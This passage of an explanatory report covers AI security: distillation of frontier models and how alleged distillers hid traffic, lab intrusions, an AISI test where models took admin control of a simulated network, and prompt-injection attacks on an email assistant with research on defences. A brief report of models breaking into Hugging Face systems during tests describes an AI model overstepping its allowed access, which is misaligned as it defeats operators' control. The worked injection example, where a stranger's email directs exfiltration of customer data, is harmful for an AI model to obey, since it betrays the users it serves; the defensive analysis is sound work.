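The last two can be hard to tell apart. If the company with the email assistant pays for a leading model and asks it to draft replies to customers, that is ordinary use. If it collects 20,000 of those drafts and fine-tunes its open-weight model on them, it is distilling, and it needs to check whether the provider's terms allow that. The requests may look the same in both cases, because the difference is in what the company does with the answers.

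Isolated storage and confidential computing do not protect against distillation, because the attacker accesses the model as a customer. RAND's SL3 controls include monitoring for malicious requests and limiting how many answers one set of credentials can obtain, but an attacker can get around that limit by opening more accounts. A million requests spread over 1,000 accounts and 30 days come to about 33 per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily send. A tighter limit would catch more distillers but also restrict paying customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes this as a general trade-off for AI companies between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

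### The September 2026 advisory

American companies had complained about distillation for some time. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published accounts of distillation. The US government promised to act that spring, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would frighten China's laboratories.

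On 8 September 2026, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published a joint advisory that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies argue that the practice is central to how these companies develop AI and no mere supplement to it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop describe the allegations against each company:

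| Company | Alleged targets and activity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaigns since late 2024 against versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to produce training data for its own models |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025; 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, used to train Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
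| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and attempted prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also describe how the companies allegedly hid their requests. They opened fraudulent accounts and sent traffic through cloud providers and resellers, some of which removed the information identifying the customer. They got around geographic restrictions with the help of a grey market of relay services known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the traffic moved automatically to another. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning the provider hides.

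The agencies allege that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it got through malicious distillation. If they are right, building such a model without a stronger one to learn from would cost more than $5.6 million.

The detail makes the accusations more credible, but outsiders can't easily check them, since most of the evidence would be in the American companies' own logs. The agencies were careful about the Chinese government's role and wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A large volume of requests from a company doesn't show how much its models gained from the answers. Investigators would need to examine the training data or compare models trained with and without those answers to find out.

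The agencies recommend better detection and more information sharing between companies and governments. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Attackers who notice a block can switch accounts, but they may train on slightly worse answers for weeks. The Next Web objects that every false positive would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. This objection is strong. If the email assistant's company sent a paid model thousands of similar support tickets a day, it could look like a distiller, and its staff would have no reason to suspect that someone had degraded the replies on purpose.

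The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy, rejected the accusations and said they were meant to attack the country's progress in AI. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. Those lawsuits don't excuse fraudulent accounts, but they weaken any general argument that nobody may train on material without permission.

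### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, two cases showed how outsiders and employees can obtain a laboratory's secrets without accessing its model weights. Early that month, a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems while taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, and its founders came from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting service.

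TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that researchers at the startup, Cathedral, spent a few days trying to break in themselves and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

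Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems containing contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Anthropic's models. It also said it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and had cut off access the same day. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had used them.

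The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was and about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry norms. Cathedral has a commercial interest in making the flaws look serious, and Anthropic has an interest in making them look minor. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, saying they revealed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

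Both sides may be largely right. If the weights were on separate systems, as good practice requires, the separation protected them. But an attacker who reads internal messages can learn who has access to the weights, what the machines are called and which employees might be worth deceiving.

Internal messages can also contain valuable research. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Someone can pass on an important part of it in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not detect. The report lists 44 attack methods and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting such knowledge.

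### The recording device at OpenAI

The other October case involved a recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI. A team searching the room for surveillance equipment found it plugged into the back of a television on 30 September. The FBI arrested an engineer from OpenAI's product team on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "no indications" that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

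Prosecutors later said they found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations in September. Mint's *OpenAI spying case* reports that they allege many of these contain discussions of possible trade secrets and that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no covert links to its government.

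The engineer pleaded not guilty to one charge of illegally intercepting conversations. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that on 24 November a judge ordered his release on $1 million bail, having found the prosecution's evidence insufficient to keep him in custody. The allegations about the recordings have not yet been tested at trial, which is due in January 2027.

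Whatever the court decides, the search worked as RAND intends it to at SL3, but a search of the room would not have found a phone in an employee's pocket. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段* dates the alleged installation to about 28 September, so this device was probably in place for only a couple of days. If prosecutors are right about dozens of recordings throughout September, someone made most of them by other means.

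Developers also have to contain the models they are testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into part of Hugging Face's systems during tests, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026).

### The AI Security Institute's network test

RAND sorted attackers mainly by their skills and resources. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that suggests attackers may soon need much less of both. For the test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network had separate areas for ordinary business, administration and research, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers.

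Each AI model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research area. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one never did:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
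| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in earlier tests. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

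Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers that face the outside. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

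Twelve successes in a row are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the meaning of "hardened" can vary widely between tests.

For a company that protects weights, the extra starting access matters less than the absence of defenders. The access is close to what RAND tells developers to assume at SL3, where an attacker may be an insider or have an unknown flaw to exploit. But a median run took over 15 hours, which would have given a good security team a chance to notice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable team. He still wants organisations to reassess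 their risks, and the NCSC advises them to treat assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Zero Energy also stopped at administrative control. A thief would still have to find the weights and move terabytes out unnoticed. An administrator's account may let a thief switch off software that limits copying, but not change a limit built into separate hardware. The test therefore strengthens the case for RAND's SL4 controls, even at companies that don't expect a foreign intelligence agency to attack them.

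AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, so the result is a fairly good guide to what someone could do with stolen weights, but a poor one to what a criminal could do with an ordinary subscription. Model theft is therefore becoming both more dangerous and harder to prevent.

### The cost of high security

Strict security slows research. Limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people would exclude many of the researchers who now work with them. RAND argues that better interfaces can reduce this conflict by letting staff run experiments without being able to copy the weights. This works well for people who only need the model's answers, but it is harder for researchers who want to alter the weights or study the calculations inside the model, including those investigating whether it is safe.

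RAND expects SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical failure. A company that adopted these rules when its competitors did not would probably fall behind them, which is an argument for common requirements or public support. A proposal published by the think tank IFP calls for a national effort to reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, treats researchers' productivity as one of the things a standard has to protect.

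Delay is also risky, because some of the measures, such as redesigning data centres, take years. RAND therefore advises companies that will need a high level soon to start on the slowest measures while they are still completing the lower levels. A developer that waits until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5 will already have stored it at a lower security level.

The conflict with open publication is sharper, because nobody can publish weights and keep them secret. Once a developer has released a model, RAND sees no value in guarding the developer's own copies against theft. Open release has large benefits. The company with the email assistant could inspect, fine-tune and run its model privately only because a developer had released the weights.

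Critics of strict secrecy can also argue that AI secrets don't last long. Open-weight models trailed the leading ones in cyber ability by six to ten months in AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, and by less in later ones. AISI thinks abilities like those shown in the December test may reach open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. On that schedule, protecting a model's weights would delay wider access to similar abilities by perhaps a year.

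A year can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that such a model would find. How much a company should slow its research to gain that year depends on the model. SL2 may be enough for a system that sorts support tickets, but a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 justifies much slower research. Developers need to decide this before they publish the weights, because they cannot recall a released model any more than a stolen one.

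## Securing a model in use

Once the email assistant is running, an attacker may be able to misuse it with a single email, without stealing its weights or tampering with its components.

### How an email can control the assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to read the morning's messages and open a ticket for each complaint. One message, from a stranger, complains about a late delivery and also tells the assistant to send a certain customer's contact details to an outside address. The program around the model adds the message to the model's input, after the employee's request. The model treats the stranger's instruction as part of its task, so its output includes requests to look up the customer and send an email. The program carries out both because the assistant's account has permission to do so.

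Without logging in to anything, an attacker can trick an AI assistant into using permissions that the attacker lacks. Security specialists call a system in the assistant's position a confused deputy. The attack is hard to notice because the assistant is using its own permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a scenario in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account did everything.

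Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the one trying to get around the model's restrictions. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two call for different responses. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request. In the email case, the employee's request is legitimate and refusing it would leave the complaints unanswered, so the model has to ignore the injected paragraph and still use the rest of the message.

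Companies often use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" loosely. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 commercial models, but the techniques it lists, such as role play and gradual escalation over a conversation, better fit the definition of a jailbreak. Someone buying a model for an email assistant would learn little from those scores about how it handles an email containing malicious instructions.

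### The comparison with SQL injection

The fourth assumption behind secure development guidance is that a program can keep instructions apart from data. Databases show what this means in practice. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the company's ticket system has a search box for surnames, and a careless programmer pastes whatever the user types into the command. A search for Smith works:

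```
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

A search for O'Brien doesn't:

```
SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to interpret the remaining letters as part of the command. Here it only reports an error, but an attacker could type something that forms a working command, which is SQL injection. Sending the command and the name separately, the standard remedy, is called a parameterised query:

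```
Command:  SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE surname = ?
Value:    O'Brien
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the value, so the programmer doesn't need to predict what attackers will type.

A language model has no equivalent of that question mark. The program gives it the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses all of them to predict the next one. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as data and train the model to respect them. This makes attacks harder, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing beyond its training makes the model follow them. One attack that He and colleagues tested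 imitates the formatting that separates the parts of a conversation.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. His judgement is about current models. Someone may yet design one that handles instructions and data separately, but the fourth assumption fails for the models companies can use today.

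It still holds for the ordinary programs around the model. If the ticket system uses parameterised queries, the assistant can't be used to inject a new command into the database. But the assistant can still request the wrong customer's record, because that is a valid query.

According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases were central to many websites and few sites had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way, and that this time they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

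### What training and filters achieve

Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed. The main method is adversarial training, in which they collect injections that work on a model and retrain it to ignore them while finishing the user's task. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes doing this on a large scale, using automated attackers that produce far more varied examples than earlier methods did.

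The results depend heavily on how persistent the attacker is. A static attack uses text written in advance, while an adaptive attacker sees the result and tries again. Meta-SecAlign is a family of models trained to resist injection. *Learning to Inject* (2026) found that static attacks never succeeded against the 70-billion-weight version, but attacks from a model trained to write them succeeded 21.88% of the time. By October, *SecPO* (2026) reported that the latest adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. It proposes a stronger form of training, though newer attacks may defeat that too.

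*PISmith* (2026) found the same thing with a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Every static attack failed, while the paper's own trained attacker reached a success rate of 95%, though that figure may allow ten attempts per task. A vendor's claim to block all known attacks is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker who can keep sending emails.

More attacks in the training data don't necessarily help either. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm (He et al.) compared two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, by running both against two small open-weight models on 560 practice tasks. They saved every injection that worked, then retrained the models on each tool's saved injections using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it tries the tasks itself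 and receives a reward for finishing them without obeying the attacker.

The researchers tested each retrained model on 40 different tasks with three new attacks, one static and two that could make around 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of the most effective attack in each case:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
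| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith found more attacks on both models, yet training on its collection left the model easier to hijack in three of the four tests. Two of those three gaps are small, at one task and two tasks out of 40. For Llama-8B, the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those tests are little help in judging the effect of having more attacks. Only the first row has both a much larger collection (7,132 attacks against 4,282) and a large gap, and even that gap could be partly due to chance. The study compares retrained models with each other, so it doesn't show that retraining is worse than doing nothing.

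The explanation from He and colleagues is still plausible. An attack tool that finds a successful trick tends to repeat it in new words, because it gets the same reward each time. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. RL-Hammer satisfied its check partly by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant material. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

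He and colleagues therefore built a system, PIPETTE, that sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that static attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Adaptive attackers still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The test was hard because the researchers had chosen tasks where simple attacks worked on an unprotected model. But the attackers' model was small, and a criminal could use a much better one.

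Filters are the other common defence. A filter checks each message before it reaches the model and removes anything that looks like an injection. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE, because the filter had removed whole documents, including the information the agent needed. At the company, a filter like this could discard a genuine complaint because it had an attacker's paragraph at the bottom.

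Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that injections developed on small open models did not work on leading ones such as GPT-5. This obstacle gives little protection to the company with the email assistant, because attackers can develop injections on the assistant's own base model. The study also found that some injections worked on tasks and in settings they were not developed for.

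### Limiting what the assistant can do

If some prompt injections will always succeed, the company has to limit the damage they can do. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, and they work because a normal program enforces them, whatever the model outputs. For this reason, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to manage AI agents within their existing security frameworks.

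**Least privilege** means giving an account only the access it needs. ASD's ACSC gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive access. David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger may open a support ticket but not read customer records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to read those records while handling a stranger's email. The drawback is that when a real customer emails about an order, the assistant can log the question, but an employee has to look up the answer.

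The rule also applies to what the model learned in fine-tuning. The company trained its assistant on contracts and old tickets, and no permission setting can keep the model from repeating their contents. If the assistant writes to outsiders, the company should use a version trained only on material that outsiders may see, although that version's drafts will probably be less well informed.

**A separate identity** gives the assistant its own account and keys. Agents that employees build often run on their creators' credentials instead, according to Nudge Security research reported in Help Net Security's *Week in review*. If the email assistant used a sales manager's account, an attacker could use an injection to reach everything the manager could, and nobody could tell from the logs whether the assistant or the manager had acted. If the assistant has its own account, the company can shut it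 out in a minute without locking out the manager. This control barely reduces the assistant's usefulness, but somebody has to set up the account and grant it access to each mailbox.

**Human approval** is most valuable for actions that are harmful or hard to undo. ASD's ACSC wants the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. For the email assistant, these might include sending a message outside the company, changing a customer's bank details and deleting a record. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments rather than a summary from the model, because the same injection could have influenced the summary. If the assistant drafts 400 external replies a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each, approval takes more than three hours a day.

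**Logging** can reveal an attack early, though it doesn't prevent one. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool requests are worth investigating. If the assistant tried to open the payroll system five times after emails from the same address, someone should check those emails. He suggests companies consider recording the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. ASD's ACSC warns that such logs are huge and repetitive, and recommends keeping agents from writing to them. The 2026 cloud security report from Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace what their agents did. Besides taking storage and staff time, logging's main drawback is that it reduces privacy.

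**Network limits** restrict where the assistant can send data. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the NCSC's interim advice from August recommends blocking all connections the operator hasn't specifically allowed, using short-lived credentials, and having a way to halt an agent. The company could let the assistant connect only to the mail server and the ticket system. The assistant then couldn't follow a link in a message or check a parcel on a courier's website. It could still send data out by email, so the company also needs to restrict the addresses it can write to.

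**Separating untrusted text from tools** takes more work. One copy of the model reads a stranger's email but has no tools and can return only a few fixed items, such as an order number and one of eight categories. An ordinary program checks that the number has the right format and that the category is on the list, then passes both to a second copy, which can use tools but never receives the email. An attacker could still get a complaint filed under the wrong category, but couldn't fit an instruction into those fields. Letting the first copy pass on a free-text summary would remove most of the protection, because the summary could contain an instruction. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

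This design is the closest thing to a parameterised query, and it restores the fourth assumption for the system even though that assumption still fails for the model. It suits routine messages much better than unusual ones. A customer's message about a damaged sofa, a wrong invoice and a change of address doesn't fit into one category, so a person has to handle it.

### Whether the assistant is still worth having

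With all these controls, the assistant can sort messages, open tickets and prepare drafts, but it can't do much on its own. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, who accepts that such limits reduce capability and speed and considers this a familiar trade-off in cybersecurity. ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an assistant that reads everyone's email but allow one that sorts a shared support mailbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice from the NCSC that an organisation shouldn't deploy an agent it can't understand, monitor or contain.

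An assistant with an employee's permissions is riskier than the employee, even if it makes fewer mistakes with ordinary mail. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails every day, and companies manage that risk without taking away their access to customer records. The comparison is fair for a single email. But the assistant's base model is public, so an attacker can rehearse on it hundreds of times, which isn't possible with a copy of an employee. A trick that fools the assistant in one mailbox is also likely to work in the others, because every mailbox at the company uses the same fine-tuned version, while a trick that fools one employee won't necessarily fool the rest.

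NIST, the NSA and CISA published further advice in October 2026, but it covers a different problem. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* concerns agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, and its definition excludes actions directed by an attacker.

### Updating a model

The company will eventually want to replace the model, perhaps with one trained to resist injection better. Unlike a patch to a few lines of code, retraining can change any of a model's weights and may affect tasks unrelated to the reason for the update.

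He and colleagues found that Llama-8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks, which contained no attack, before retraining and 15 after supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks. Qwen3-4B fell from 60 tasks to 48 with the same training. The models had probably learned to stop whenever a document contained something phrased as a command. That would be a serious fault in a support mailbox, where nearly every customer asks the company to do something. Qwen3-4B completed 63 tasks after PIPETTE's training, so retraining doesn't always cause this damage, but the company can't know whether it has damaged a model without testing.

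Changing a model's settings can affect its security. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Someone who later turned it off to save money might not think of this as a security decision.

The company should therefore keep a set of tests and run all of them after every change to the model, its instructions or its settings. It could use a few hundred old support tickets with known correct outcomes, together with injection attempts from an adaptive attacker. ASD's ACSC notes that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice, so running the tests once isn't enough. Permissions are simpler to check because they don't depend on which model is running. For example, changing the model won't give the assistant's account access to the payroll system if it had none before.

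Small changes in a model's resistance to attack are hard to detect. Cisco suggests that providers hold back a new model for review if it does more than three percentage points worse against the most successful types of attack. In a test with 40 tasks, a single task changes the result by 2.5 points. A tester would need roughly 1,800 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the attack success rate from 10% to 13%. A model developer can run that many, but a company with one email assistant will probably have to rely on the developer's figures and use its own tests to find larger problems.

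ASD's ACSC recommends introducing agents in phases and keeping a way to return to a version known to work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, which sets out Australian government policy, also calls for a way to restore the last known safe state. For the email assistant, this means saving the old weights along with the adapter, instructions, settings and connector versions, because the old model may not work properly with the new instructions. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep the old version for as long as it likes, but a customer of a hosted service can use it only while the provider offers it. Restoring the old version also restores any weakness the update was meant to fix, so the company may have to switch off the sending tool until it has a version that passes both the ordinary tests and the injection tests.

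## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

The company with the email assistant needs to know when someone finds a flaw in a component it uses. For ordinary software, it can follow public vulnerability records, which scanning programs compare with the software on its machines. It would learn of a flaw in its model from these records only if the people who write them count such flaws as vulnerabilities.

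### CVE, CWE and CVSS

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2026-0770, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and many are vendors that assign them for their own products. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) report 480 CNAs in total and 46,959 new records in a year.

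CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies flaws by the type of mistake that causes them. SQL injection is CWE-89. Hundreds of products may contain that mistake, and each would have its own CVE identifier. A CWE label should describe the cause of a flaw, not its effect, because dozens of mistakes can lead to stolen data and a developer needs to know which one to correct.

CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Whoever scores the flaw chooses from fixed answers about how an attack works and what it damages, and each answer has a numerical weight. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

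- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four letters stand for the attacker's starting point, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a flaw in a monitoring product called REMS, where a logged-in user can trick the chat assistant into revealing its hidden instructions. The only damage is a low loss of confidentiality, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84, which brings the score to 4.3, or "medium".

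The base score doesn't account for whether anyone is using the flaw or how much the product matters to a particular company. CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have already used. NIST used to add its own severity scores to CVE records, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agency no longer routinely does so if the CNA has supplied one. A customer may therefore see only the score that a vendor gave its own product.

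### The CVE programme's definition

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. After a semicolon, the definition continues with conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". It is unclear whether the second half restates the first or extends it. This matters for AI because a user who gets a model to write malware may violate the provider's policy without harming the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

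CNAs must not accept or refuse a report solely because the product uses AI. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. If a reasonable effort doesn't settle the question, they should lean towards assigning one. They should not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. A vulnerability in the email assistant itself would not get one, because the company built the assistant for its own staff, but a vulnerability in the framework or connectors inside it could.

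### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five kinds of flaw. The last column is an interpretation of the general rules, and individual CNAs may decide differently.

| Flaw | Guarantee broken | Product at fault | Who could fix it | CVE identifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-access flaw in an AI tool | Confidentiality, and integrity if the attacker can also change files | The tool | The tool's developers | Yes |
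| Code that runs when someone loads a model file | Potentially all three, on the machine that loads it | The loading software | That software's developers | Usually |
| Prompt injection that exposes private data | Confidentiality | The application around the model | The application's developers | Yes, if the product is public |
| Jailbreak | Often none of the three, though it breaks the provider's usage policy | The model and its filters | The model's provider, in part | Normally no |
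| Weights with a hidden trigger | Integrity, and others depending on the hidden behaviour | The model | The publisher, by withdrawing or replacing it | Possibly |

The first case is based on MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. In November 2026, CISA added a flaw in the tool, CVE-2026-133968, to its catalogue because attackers were using it, according to the notice reproduced in NewsBreak's *CISA adds two known exploited vulnerabilities to catalog*. The flaw is a path traversal, a type that lets someone reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use. On a hospital's server, those could include patients' scans. The entry *monailabel*, from the security company Pentest-Tools, links to an advisory from the MONAI project, which maintains the tool.

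The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Windmill Flaw to Read Arbitrary Server Files Without Authentication* (2026) describes the same type of flaw in Windmill, a platform for developers. The program added a user's filename to a folder path without checking it, so an attacker could type "../" to move up to other folders. Windmill's developers fixed this by checking the filename. The same report covers a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let outsiders run code without logging in. One security firm's sensors recorded 137 attempts to exploit it from 46 addresses. Neither flaw depended on anything specific to AI, and CVE handles such cases well.

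When code is hidden in a model file, the vulnerability is in the software that runs the code. The file itself doesn't count, because the rules exclude general-purpose malicious code. CNAs should normally treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. A library that has always warned users about pickle files might therefore qualify for the exception, but one whose "safe" loading mode still runs hidden code would not, because this is contrary to what users were explicitly told.

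Prompt injection is also fairly easy to classify if it exposes private data. Suppose the company had bought its assistant from a vendor, and a stranger's email made the assistant send out customer records. The vendor's product gave the model both the stranger's text and access to the records, and the vendor could remove that combination in a new version. The model's developer could only make the attack less likely to succeed.

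Jailbreaks are harder to fit into the definition. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* don't mention them, but they tell CNAs not to count ways around "inherently imperfect detection", which is a fair description of a model's training to refuse certain requests. The 2024 version made an exception for products that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The current version replaces this with exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. A vendor's exaggerated claim to stop jailbreaks is therefore a weaker reason to assign an identifier than it was under the 2024 version. The rules set no success rate at which a defence becomes fundamentally ineffective.

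CNAs may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious. This rule clearly covers weights that an attacker swapped on a model hub. It may not cover a model whose developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages, since nobody modified the finished product. The rules exclude flaws that someone created for research, so experimental poisoned models, such as those of Hu and colleagues, don't qualify.

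### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that identifiers for individual models would nearly always be a mistake. The argument has four premises:

1. A CVE should track a specific, fixable weakness that breaks a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. In most attacks on a model, the model works as intended. It calculates outputs from inputs in the usual way, even if an attacker uses those outputs to copy it, recover training data or obtain forbidden content.
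3. These attacks work against models in general, so an identifier for one model tells its users nothing they can act on.
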